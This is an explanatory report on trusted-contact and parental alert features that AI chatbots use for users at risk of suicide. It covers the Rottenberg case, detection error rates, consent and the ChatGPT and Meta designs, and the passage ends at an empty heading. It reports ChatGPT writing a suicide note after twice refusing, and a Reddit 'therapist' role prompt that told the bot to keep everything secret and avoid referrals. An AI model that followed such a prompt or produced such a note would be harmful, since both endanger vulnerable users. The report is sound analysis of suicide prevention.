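# Trusted Contacts in AI Assistant Safety for At-Risk Users

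## Why an AI assistant might alert someone the user knows

A trusted contact is someone a user names in advance for an online service to alert if it detects a serious safety concern. The arrangement is new to AI assistants. OpenAI added parental controls with safety alerts for teenagers' accounts to ChatGPT in September 2025, and a Trusted Contact feature for adults in May 2026. Psychiatry has used related ideas for longer. Clinicians have asked suicidal patients to name supporters, trained families to live with psychotic illness, and helped patients write down, while well, how they want others to treat them in a crisis.

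### The Rottenberg case

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had recently left her job as a public health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in early February 2025. The fullest account is NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). She was living with her parents that winter, and they knew she slept badly and worried about finding work. By Thanksgiving she was using the word "depression." Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a therapist. Her parents, therapist and best friend did not know she was thinking about suicide.

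She had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, after setting it up as a therapist named Harry with a prompt popular on Reddit. Months after her death, the friend asked to see her laptop and found the chat log. Its nearly 1,800 pages included recipes, cover letters, questions about medication and plain statements that she was thinking of suicide.

Much of the bot's advice was sound. It urged her to see a professional, gave her the number of the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline (988, by call or text) and suggested a safety plan, a short written list of warning signs, coping steps and people to call, normally made with a clinician. But it also failed badly when it wrote a suicide note after twice refusing to. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention non-profit, read the log for NPR and noticed a less obvious failure, which was that the bot never explored why Rottenberg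 did not want to talk to her therapist or anyone else. Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, made a similar point in an essay for The New York Times, part of which appears in Up@dawn 2.0's *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025). Reiley does not think the chatbot killed her daughter, but she wrote that it "catered to Sophie's impulse to hide the worst".

The case is good evidence that explicit warnings can appear only in a chat log, even when the person lives with attentive and unusually well-informed relatives. It is also evidence that advice to tell someone may not be enough, because it relies on a person who is ashamed and frightened to act on it. An alert would have given Rottenberg's parents, who were in the same house, information they did not have.

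The case is much weaker evidence about cause. Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have spilled over into her real relationships, and that her daughter might be alive today. She may be right, but her daughter might also have told nobody at all, and there is no way to know. It is also unclear whether her daughter would have named a contact, because she seems to have wanted to keep others out. WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple with how to ensure no one else's final conversation happens with a machine* reports that the prompt she entered told the bot to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals or outside resources.

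Such logs are also a biased sample, because reporters learn of them when someone has died, not when a person confides in a chatbot, recovers and says no more about it. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) caution in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* that media reports of single cases and untested lawsuits do not represent users as a whole or establish cause.

### How many people are in question

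Most writers take their figures from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), which estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Around 0.07% show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations) or mania (an abnormally elevated or irritable state, with racing energy and little sleep). Of all messages, 0.05% contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users fall into more than one group, so the percentages can't be added to get a total.

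To get these figures, OpenAI defined in detail what counts as a sensitive conversation, checked the definitions with outside clinicians, and estimated how often real conversations met them. Diel and colleagues note that the estimates come from the company's internal classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, and that nobody has independently verified the estimates. OpenAI warned that the numbers might change significantly, because these conversations are so rare that a small change in method has a large effect on the result.

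The published estimates of how many ChatGPT users are in distress all apply the same October 2025 percentages to a growing number of users. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applied them to 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. In August 2026, NPR used 900 million and got 1.35 million for the first group. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* records that OpenAI was claiming more than 1 billion weekly users by September. That would make about 1.5 million and 700,000 if the percentages still held, which is unknown.

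These figures count conversations that a classifier flagged, and they are a poor guide to how many people will attempt suicide. They miss anyone in danger who types nothing about it. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total either, since the same people may well return week after week. Still, even a large error would leave a great many at-risk users, the term used here for people with a raised chance of suicide, self-harm, or a psychotic or manic episode.

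### The chain an alert must complete

An alert helps the user only if all five steps in the process succeed. The service must detect the risk in a worrying message. A person or an automated system must review the flag, the internal signal that starts the process, and decide that it deserves action. The notification, which is the message to the contact or parent, must arrive. The recipient must then do something useful, and that response must leave the user safer than if no notification had been sent.

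At the time of Rottenberg's case, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Its investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report syndicated in Khaleej Times. Better detection also did not guarantee that anyone else would be told. In the approach described in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the model pointed suicidal users to helplines, while a small human team reviewed conversations about plans to harm other people.

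Risk often builds up over days, and a system that reads each chat separately will miss this. OpenAI therefore now uses safety summaries that carry relevant context from one conversation to another. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, these summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is decent, but it means some summaries contain mistakes about what the user said.

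Reviewing messages takes people and time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that was assigned to review millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up. Even a correct decision may not help a suicidal user if it comes three days late.

The most direct test so far of whether alerts reach the contact involved teenagers' accounts. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. No parent was alerted about these accounts; alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), OpenAI objected that a link takes several hours to become active and that the testers had not waited long enough.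 The testers replied that several of their accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts. Outsiders cannot tell where the process failed. The detector may have missed the conversations, a reviewer may have dismissed them, or the message may never have been sent. The institute's earlier piece, *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, had listed among the unknowns how long notifications take to reach parents and how often the system fails to send one it should.

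The company does not control the last two links. A contact may be asleep, on a plane, or too frightened to call. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person with intent to die needs a human trained in assessing suicide risk who can connect them to care. Few friends and relatives fit that description, though they may be able to stay with the person and help find someone who does. Rottenberg's father was far better equipped than most. Even a prompt, loving response can change nothing, or make matters worse if the user feels exposed and stops confiding in both people and AI.

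Modest failure rates also compound. If each of the five links held 80% of the time once the previous one had held (an invented figure), the whole chain would work in about 33% of cases. A company that reports only how many alerts it sent has measured the third link but not the outcome.

### Consent given in advance

The most obvious objection to alerts is that they break a confidence. Some people tell a chatbot things because nobody they know is listening. One response is to make the feature opt-in, so it stays off until the user turns it on, ideally well before any crisis.

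For that choice to count, the user must have had decision-making capacity when making it, meaning the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. A diagnosis alone does not determine whether someone has this capacity. A woman with schizophrenia may be able to decide in March that her sister should be told about any relapse, but unable to weigh the same question in June, when she is convinced that her sister works for the police.

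By June she has lost insight, the recognition that her beliefs or mood might be symptoms of an illness. People in a manic episode may feel better than they have in years and see nothing to treat. To people in psychosis, including those whose delusions grow alongside long chatbot use, a worried phone call can look like part of a plot against them. People often stop wanting to ask for help in the same week that the illness makes them need it. This is the main argument for getting consent in advance, since the user may no longer be able to agree to an alert by the time it matters.

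Many people who have suicidal thoughts without psychosis or mania can still understand and weigh decisions, and a service should not infer incapacity from the thoughts alone. But the thoughts do distort how they weigh those decisions. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, explained in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) that people who are seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. Someone who believes that sees naming a contact as another way of burdening people.

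Whiteside and her colleagues held focus groups with members of peer support groups who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. Participants wanted to be able to set up a contact in advance, "while they were thinking clearly". However, they had already found others to talk to. Lockman thought that people who have never opened up to anyone may be more reluctant to respond when a chatbot suggests signing up. Rottenberg had not opened up to anyone about her suicidal thoughts, and an opt-in feature may be least likely to reach people in that position.

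Advance consent can also become outdated. A user may name her partner as a contact in January and be trying to leave that partner by summer. The user has to know beforehand what the contact will learn, because agreeing to a two-line message doesn't mean agreeing to share a transcript.

The hardest case is a user who agreed to the alert while well but objects to it during a crisis. If the service obeys the objection, the alert fails in the situation the user set it up for. Overriding the objection means judging that the user has lost the capacity to decide, which a chatbot is badly placed to do from text alone.

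### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly false flags when what it looks for is rare. Three measures are needed to explain why. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the detector flags. Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that concern someone who is at risk, and it is the measure that matters most to the person receiving an alert.

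If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% is the true rate, 1,500 of every 1,000,000 users are at risk. In this example, a detector catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (a specificity of 99%). Both of the detector's rates are invented for illustration.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
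| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 11,335 flags, 1,350 (about 12%) are right. If every flag went straight to a contact, roughly seven in eight alerts would concern someone who was not at risk. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase the share of correct flags only to about 13%. That share depends mostly on specificity. For half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.135% of the users who are not at risk, or one in 740.

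In a footnote, OpenAI describes the same trade-off as one between precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity), and accepts some false positives in order to get useful recall. OpenAI does not give the values for its own detector in the post, so the 12% is an illustration rather than a finding about ChatGPT.

Human review can considerably reduce the share of alerts that are false. Suppose, again with invented rates, that reviewers discard 90% of the false flags and keep 90% of the true ones. About 1,215 true alerts and 1,000 false ones then go out, and the positive predictive value rises from 12% to roughly 55%. However, reviewers also discard the flags of 135 people whom the detector had correctly identified, and they never see the 150 whom it missed.

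The workload could also be large. At the example's rates, a service with 1 billion weekly users would produce over 11 million flags a week, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 47,000 full-time reviewers. Only users who have a contact need this kind of review, so the actual workload depends on how many sign up. Reviewers will also sometimes disagree. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time when rating whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable. Judging a person's risk is a different task from judging a reply, but there is little reason to think it is easier.

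The table makes alerts look worse than they would be in one respect, because it sorts people into only two groups. Some of the 9,985 would be lonely or depressed and might be glad of a call. Others would be novelists, nurses, or people worried about a friend. A false alert about one of them would lead a parent or partner to believe something frightening and untrue, on the word of a company that has read that person's private messages.

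### Five questions for every case

Alert systems and psychiatric programmes differ in many details, but five questions bring out the differences that bear on safety.

1. Who chooses the contact? It may be the user, a parent, a clinician or the service itself. A contact chosen by the user is more likely to be someone the user trusts, provided that nobody stood over them while they chose.

2. What triggers the alert? A single sentence, a pattern over weeks and a reviewer's judgement will each catch different people and raise different false alarms.

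3. What does the alert disclose? A bare request to check in protects privacy but may leave the recipient guessing. A transcript tells them a great deal, some of which the user may never have wanted anyone to read.

4. How does someone prepare the recipient? A contact who agreed to the role months ago and knows what to say is in a different position from one who learns of it from a text message at midnight.

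5. Who can stop it? The user may be able to cancel the arrangement at any time, only while well, or not at all, and the contact may or may not have a way to withdraw. The answer decides whose judgement prevails when the user's wishes in a crisis contradict the ones they expressed before it.

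## ChatGPT's Trusted Contact for adults

OpenAI began to roll out Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026, just over seven months after it introduced alerts to parents. The adult feature gives more control to the user, who decides whether to have a contact, picks the person and can remove them at any time. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) justifies the feature with expert guidance that social connection is among the most important protections against suicide. That guidance is about having people to turn to, and it doesn't show that a message from a software company has the same effect. OpenAI cites no study that tested such a message.

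### From nomination to notice

The user goes to Settings, selects "Trusted contact" and enters the name and email address of one adult. A phone number is optional, but OpenAI recommends adding it. The contact does not need a ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* advises users to talk to the person first and suggests opening lines, including one for saying what kind of check-in the user would like.

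ChatGPT then sends the person an invitation that explains the role. The feature starts working only when they accept, and the invitation expires after a week. According to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*, if someone declines, the user cannot invite them again. The user learns only that the person is unable to take the role at this time. This wording is tactful, but a user who already feels like a burden may assume the worst about the person's reasons.

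To correct a contact's phone number, the user has to remove the contact and send a new invitation. The new details take effect only when the contact accepts again, so the user can be without a trusted contact until then. A contact who wants to leave the role must write to OpenAI's support team, and the removal can take up to a week. During that time, the contact could still receive a notice.

Once the feature is active, automated systems look for conversations in which the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious safety concern. When they flag one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to reach out first, and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the case, and OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, ChatGPT notifies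 the contact by email, text message, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app.

OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* includes a sample message to a contact. The message names the user and says "they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern", but it includes no transcript or summary. It asks the contact to reach out, links to advice and warns that the system may have misread the conversation. It also tells the contact, "You're not responsible for keeping them safe".

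This keeps the chat log private but discloses what may be the most sensitive fact in it. It also gives the contact very little to act on, because the sample includes no indication of how urgent the situation looks and describes the conversation only as recent. A sister could receive the same message whether the user had mentioned a wish not to wake up or a plan for suicide that evening, and she would have to ask which it was.

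OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* recommends asking about suicide calmly and directly, and notes that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts. It warns against guilt and against phrases that minimise what the person feels. If the user doesn't answer, the contact should try another channel or another trusted person, and should call emergency services if the danger seems immediate. The advice is sound and would work best if contacts read it when they accept the role. However, the published steps don't require this, and many contacts will probably first open it when they receive a notice.

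### Who and what the feature leaves out

Trusted Contact works only on personal accounts, not in workspaces shared through an employer or university. Each account can have only one contact, so there is no one else to notify if that person is unreachable or is the cause of the distress. When NPR tested the feature in September 2026, OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that it did not yet work in voice conversations and that the company was working on it. OpenAI appears not to have announced any change by early December.

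The trigger for an alert is less clear than it should be. OpenAI's launch post referred to users who discuss harming themselves, and said the notice would mention self-harm. Its later help pages describe the trigger as talk of suicide, and the sample notice also mentions suicide. Many people injure themselves without wanting to die, so a user who signed up in May with self-harm in mind might reasonably expect an alert that the current wording doesn't cover. OpenAI may have narrowed the trigger or only changed its wording. It should say which, because users can't consent to an alert without knowing what triggers it.

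Neither wording lists psychosis or mania as a trigger. A man who has stopped sleeping, believes he has a mission and is giving away his savings could tell ChatGPT all of this without a notice being sent, as long as he never mentions suicide. The case for consent given in advance is strongest for people who may not recognise that they are ill, but the feature currently covers them only if they also have suicidal thoughts.

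### Does the warning teach people to hide?

ChatGPT always warns the user before human reviewers see the conversation. OpenAI says that if no warning appears, reviewers will not see the conversation and the contact will not be notified.

This rule renews, when it matters, the consent that the user may have given months ago. It also prepares the user for a worried phone call and gives them a chance to speak to their friend first, since even an hour is long enough to send a text. Speaking first is better for both people because the friend can ask the user questions that the notice cannot answer.

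People may learn from the same rule what not to type. A user who sees a warning immediately after writing a sentence can work out that the sentence caused it. If she does not want her brother to know, she may put things more mildly next time or keep them to herself. Her brother would then not be alerted, and ChatGPT would lose the cues that lead it to suggest a helpline or a safety plan. If she has told nobody else, there would be no remaining sign that she is in danger.

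NDTV raised this worry in May 2026, asking whether users would stop being honest with a chatbot that might alert a parent or spouse, but it offered no data. It also called the chatbot a "mandatory reporter", a term for professionals legally required to report certain dangers. The term does not fit a feature that stays off until the user turns it on. But the misunderstanding could itself do harm, because people who believe ChatGPT now tells users' families may hold back even if they never enrolled.

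No study appears to have measured whether people write differently after a warning of this kind. The nearest evidence is a survey, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), of 202 US adults who had used a chatbot for emotional support and had recent mental health problems. In the past year, 51.5% had wished to be dead or thought of killing themselves. The most common reason for turning to AI instead of a person was not wanting to burden or worry someone (62.4%). Just over half feared judgement or misunderstanding, and 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. For some, that last fear was practical. One participant cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to look after him if a hospital admitted her.

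An alert causes much of what these people were trying to avoid. This gives them a motive to hide their thoughts to prevent one, though it doesn't prove they would.

Survey participants also ranked six possible AI replies to an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts by preference. Three replies kept the conversation going, and three offered crisis resources or a handoff to a human. Varadarajan and colleagues subtracted the average rank of the resource and handoff replies from that of the conversational replies. The resulting score ranges from −3 to +3, and a positive score means a preference for resources or handoff. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year scored +1.30, those with any such thoughts +0.54, and those with two or more markers of risk +0.07.

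A score near zero means that the people at highest risk had no clear preference as a group, not that they rejected outside help. Immediate connection to a human divided the whole sample, with 21.8% ranking it first and 24.8% ranking it last. The question was also hypothetical, and a handoff to a human differs from a message to a friend the user picked. Still, the group the feature is meant for showed the least interest in outside involvement. The same participants ranked transparency about the limits of privacy second among seven qualities they wanted from AI support, ahead of warmth and crisis detection. So they would probably object more to an unannounced alert than to being warned that one could be sent.

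*LLMs for health (2026)* reports an experiment on people's willingness to tell chatbots about physical and psychological health topics. Those who saw more risk in the chatbot were less willing to disclose, but the link was modest. When the analysis included both perceived risk and perceived benefit, the coefficients were −0.18 for risk and +0.46 for benefit. If that pattern applies to suicidal thoughts, which is a large assumption, people who find ChatGPT useful may keep confiding in it despite some unease.

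*Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure (2026)* is about Reddit posts, not chatbots. Participants imagined how a fictional user would react to a warning that her post could reveal her identity. They mostly pictured her rewriting the risky parts, and rarely leaving the site. Vaguer wording is a sensible compromise in a post about one's job, but in a conversation about suicide it is what a detector is most likely to miss. More hopefully, one participant suggested that she skip the post and talk to people she trusted offline. A warning from ChatGPT could lead users to write more vaguely or to talk to people they trust, perhaps depending on the person.

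It makes more sense to keep the warning and study its effects than to remove it. Without the warning, the user would still learn of the alert when the contact called, and would have more reason to feel betrayed. OpenAI could check how many enrolled users remove their contact in the week after a warning, and compare different wordings.

### A setting that users have to find

The feature can't help users who don't know it exists. NPR reporter Rhitu Chatterjee used ChatGPT but had never seen the feature mentioned, and neither had her editor or several other users she asked. Her colleague Megan Lim installed the app for the first time, and it asked her to create an account and choose a voice, but not whether she wanted a trusted contact. When she asked about the feature, the bot replied that she might be thinking of another app. It confirmed that the feature existed only after Chatterjee insisted,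 and then explained that users had to turn it on in Settings.

The test involved a handful of people on one occasion, and the bot's confused answer may have been related to the feature not working in voice. But the main finding is that nobody in the test learned of the feature without already knowing to look for it, and that doesn't depend on the bot's answer.

Raila told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when a user's typing shows signs of suicidal thoughts and serious distress. That is late, because the user would still have to choose a person, find the setting, enter the details and wait up to a week for that person to accept the invitation. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who had read Sophie Rottenberg's chat log, tried the process and found the steps simple, but thought they might be harder for someone very upset to follow. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins said it would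 be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

Jennifer Lockman raised an objection that better timing would not resolve. If suicidal people believe that they burden others, offering the feature at a better moment will not persuade them to give someone more to worry about. She doubted that a bot could help a person past that barrier, and pointed out that it cannot replicate how a trained clinician works with a patient to choose contacts. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues supports her view that the feeling is common. About 40% of participants said they had no one they trusted to talk to, so a form that asks for a name offers them little. Many of the others had people they trusted but kept quiet to protect them.

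For that second group, Wilcox's proposal partly addresses Lockman's objection. People's belief that they are a burden tends to be strongest in a crisis, and someone who sets up a contact in a good month may feel it less. A friend's agreeing to be the contact is also slight evidence against that belief. Despite her doubts, Lockman saw the feature as another opportunity for human support.

US brokerages are an example of asking every customer for a trusted contact. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees them, and its rule *4512. Customer Account Information* requires a firm to make reasonable efforts to obtain the name of a trusted contact for every non-institutional account. The firm must explain in writing when it may contact that person, for example over suspected financial exploitation or to confirm the customer's health status. It must ask again when it periodically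 updates the customer's records. The customer may decline and still open the account.

FINRA's *Senior Investors and Trusted Contact Persons* criticises firms that ask only older customers for a trusted contact. It recommends forms that require a yes or no, or that ask "Who is your trusted contact?" instead of making an offer that is easy to skip. The required yes or no would suit ChatGPT better, because the other wording assumes that everyone has somebody, and lonely users shouldn't have to be reminded that they don't while opening an account.

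Many people have no trusted contact even where firms are required to ask for one. ThinkAdvisor's *Here's What a 'Trusted Contact' Is, and Isn't* (2023) reports a survey by FINRA's education foundation in which 38% of respondents said they had authorised one, which a FINRA executive called too low. This suggests that asking alone would not solve the problem. But the figure is a poor guide to how many ChatGPT users would agree, because fraud is less shameful to discuss than suicide, and people already expect someone to guard the money in a brokerage account.

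OpenAI has published no comparable figure. Raila told NPR that the company had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. If 1% of the roughly 1.5 million users a week who may show explicit signs of suicidal planning had an active contact, the feature would cover 15,000 people. At the brokerage survey's 38%, it would cover 570,000. If Lockman is right, enrolment is lower among suicidal users than among users in general, so overall enrolment could be respectable while enrolment among the users who most need the feature is poor.

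### Helping users reach people themselves

Some researchers would focus instead on how chatbots respond to users in crisis. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies design these responses to limit their own liability. The chatbot refuses to engage or pastes in a hotline number when the person most needs a response. A teenager who is talking about distress for the first time may take that as a rejection and not try again.

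The alternative proposed by Kaveladze and colleagues borrows from programmes that train teachers, religious leaders and other non-clinicians to notice warning signs, listen, and connect people to help. A chatbot working on this model would ask directly about suicide and respond in proportion to the answer. It would keep talking while it helped the user find a feasible next step, and might rehearse a call to a crisis line or draft a safety plan. It would be open about its limits and about privacy, and would recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objected. Kaveladze and colleagues also want regulators to consider protecting developers from liability if they follow agreed guidelines. Several of them disclose that they work or have worked for Microsoft, which makes its own chatbot. They argue for this model but did not test it in a trial, and they do not discuss alerts to trusted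 contacts.

Part of its evidence comes from *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh et al., 2025), a study by an overlapping team. It draws on written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis, and on interviews with 16 clinicians and advocates. A third of the respondents had feared judgement from other people, 32% had no access to a professional or peer at the time, and 26% did not want to be a burden. Afterwards, 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, 20% sought professional care, and 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested. None reported contacting a helpline, even where the chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent found the repeated referrals frustrating and went to sleep.

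Ajmani and colleagues build on this to develop the idea of "bridge conversations", in which the chatbot would help the user pick one person to contact and work out what to say, rather than only giving a phone number.

The results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence. The respondents came through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, an advocacy group, and described the instance they remembered best. Nearly 80% were satisfied with the chatbot. The study had no comparison group, so some of those who called a friend might have done so anyway. Most importantly for this question, only four of the 53 described turning to the chatbot while having active suicidal thoughts, so the study is mainly about people in severe distress of other kinds.

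Varadarajan and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in a larger sample. Participants whose chatbot had suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of having contacted someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting anyone. The direction of causation is again uncertain, since a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a friend to someone who has mentioned having one.

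In some respects, the notification process serves this aim by helping users tell someone themselves. It works like a bridge conversation, but with limited time to reach out before ChatGPT alerts the contact. OpenAI advises users to talk to the contact before nominating them, which may be the first time they have told anyone that they sometimes struggle. After a flag, ChatGPT suggests words for reaching out before it alerts anyone.

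A suggestion to call a friend feels different when OpenAI may write to that friend within the hour. This will push some people to call despite their reluctance. Others will feel that the company has taken the decision from them, and may shift their attention from their own distress to managing what the friend will think. OpenAI doesn't describe any way for users to report that they have already called, or any follow-up message telling them whether the reviewers sent the notice. Adding either would give users back some control.

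Whiteside says her focus groups wanted a contact "that they could reach out to" when suicidal thoughts became overwhelming. This suggests they wanted help contacting someone themselves, which is not quite the same as wanting a company to do it for them, though they might well have welcomed both.

Unlike notification, bridging also depends on the user choosing to turn to someone else. Over 60% of the respondents in Ajmani and colleagues' survey did not go on to a peer or a professional, and the proportion could be higher among people who are actively suicidal and determined to keep it secret. Even if ChatGPT had asked Rottenberg why she would not tell anyone, she might still have told no one. Ajmani and colleagues accept that bridging may be unsuitable when someone needs immediate escalation.

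So the stronger design uses both. The chatbot helps the user contact someone, and the automatic notice is sent only in serious cases where that fails. Both approaches require care in choosing the contact. For 40% of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents, the crisis began with a distressing event in a relationship. One respondent's only support was the boyfriend she was having problems with, and he might have been the only contact she could have named. A chatbot helping her decide whom to call can take those problems into account, while an automatic notice goes to whoever accepted the invitation.

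### What OpenAI has and has not published

OpenAI has described the procedure in detail and has published almost nothing about its results.

| Stage | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | A statement that adoption is "good" | How many users have an active contact, and how many invitations lapse or meet a refusal |
| Detection | The general kind of concern that counts | How many warnings users receive, and how many serious cases the system misses |
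| Review | A target of under one hour | Actual review times, and the share of flags that reviewers uphold |
| Notice | A sample text | How many notices go out, and their positive predictive value |
| Contact's response | Advice on what to say | How many contacts get in touch, and how soon |
| Effect on the user | Nothing | Whether users seek help, come to harm, remove the contact or stop confiding |

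The company must already have much of the data missing from the upper rows. According to its privacy notice for contacts, it records whether each invitation was accepted, declined, expired or withdrawn. It could publish those totals now without exposing anyone. The contact's response is harder to track because the phone call happens outside ChatGPT, but the company could start by sending the contact a short optional question a few days later.

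The last row needs a proper comparison. Researchers could ask a randomly chosen half of new users whether they want a trusted contact, leave the other half to find the setting as they do now, and follow both groups. This would show how many people say yes when asked, and might eventually show whether asking makes them safer. But OpenAI could not judge the result from chat logs alone. If users in the first group wrote less about suicide, it could mean either that friends had helped or that the users had learned to keep quiet. To find out which, researchers would have to ask users directly, outside the chat, or get their permission to consult health records.

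## Alerts to parents when teenagers discuss suicide with a chatbot

Adults who use ChatGPT decide who, if anyone, is alerted to a crisis. Alerts about teenagers go to a parent, and the teenager has much less say. OpenAI started sending these parental alerts in September 2025 and Meta in July 2026. Google appears to be building its own for Gemini.

### OpenAI's parental controls

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death that August. On 2 September, OpenAI promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) to release parental controls within a month, and it released them on 29 September. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed them with Common Sense Media. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute later tested the alerts and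 got none from its new accounts.

A parent invites the teenager by text or email, or the teenager invites the parent, and parental controls start when the other accepts. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can link to only one parent at a time. If the parents are separated, an alert goes to the linked parent, even when the teenager is staying with the other.

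Linking accounts turns the alerts on by default. Automated systems look for signs of a serious self-harm concern, and a small team of trained reviewers then judges whether the teenager is in acute distress. If so, the parent gets a text message, email or push notification. The trigger is broader than in ChatGPT's feature for adults, which currently mentions only suicide. In July 2026, OpenAI also began telling parents when it bans a linked account for violent activity. The update announcing this, on the Swedish version of OpenAI's launch post, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), excludes fiction, gaming and general anger.

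OpenAI's published description of the process for teenagers omits two parts of the adult process: a target time for reviewing the conversation and a warning to the user before a reviewer reads it. A 15-year-old may therefore learn about the alert from a frightened parent, whereas an adult would have had the chance to speak first.

The parent learns that activity on the account may indicate a serious self-harm concern, and gets links to helplines and advice. Linking accounts does not let the parent read conversations, and OpenAI says it shares only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* (2025) reports that OpenAI said parents should know enough to start a conversation while the teenager keeps some privacy. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) accepts that some alerts will be false but argues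 that this is better than staying silent.

A teenager can unlink at any time, but OpenAI then notifies the parent. This stops a teenager in crisis from quietly switching off the protection. It also means a teenager with a controlling parent can't unlink without having to explain why.

The link also lets the parent switch off voice mode or ChatGPT's memory, and set hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT. A 16-year-old who would welcome the alerts can't accept only the alerts, and may refuse the link because of the other controls.

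Many teenagers' accounts will not be linked to a parent's. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) notes that OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's consent, but a parent can consent without linking accounts. The alerts also stop when OpenAI identifies a user as 18 or older, which it sometimes does before they turn 18. A 17-year-old whom OpenAI has moved to the adult version by mistake can verify their age, but must then accept a new invitation before the alerts resume. When a user does turn 18, the family loses the alerts unless the user separately sets up a trusted contact.

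### Meta sends an alert when it is unsure

On 16 July 2026, Meta introduced alerts to parents when their teenagers discuss suicide with its chatbot, Meta AI. Only parents who use Instagram's supervision tools receive them. The alerts launched first in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, and Meta promised to extend them to supervising parents everywhere by the end of the year.

Meta built a separate AI system to find conversations in which a teenager refers, even subtly, to hurting themselves. A person reviews every conversation the system flags before Meta sends an alert. Meta says this rule applies while it is still improving its detection, so the review may not be permanent.

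Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI* that the alert leaves out the teenager's exact words and comes with expert advice on raising the subject. ConnectSafely's *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk* (2026) explains that supervising parents can already see the general topics their teenager has discussed with Meta AI over the past seven days. A parent who receives an alert can check those topics for what may have prompted it.

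Meta's policy is to alert the parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous. In the invented example from the first section, about 55% of alerts were right after review. Suppose the reviewers in that example also sent alerts in ambiguous cases, and so kept 98% of the true flags instead of 90% but discarded only half of the false ones. They would then send 1,323 true alerts and about 4,990 false ones, and only 21% would be right. The policy would reach 108 more teenagers at risk and produce about 4,000 more false alerts, or 37 for each extra teenager.

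Many parents would accept that trade-off, since a false alert in a kind household may lead to nothing worse than an awkward talk. But in a violent household, it could endanger a teenager who had not been at risk of suicide. Meta says it will monitor whether it has set the threshold correctly, but it has not said what it will measure. Its announcement also mentions feedback from more than 75 clinicians, but they reviewed the chatbot's replies to teenagers, which doesn't test the alerts.

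### Contacting emergency services

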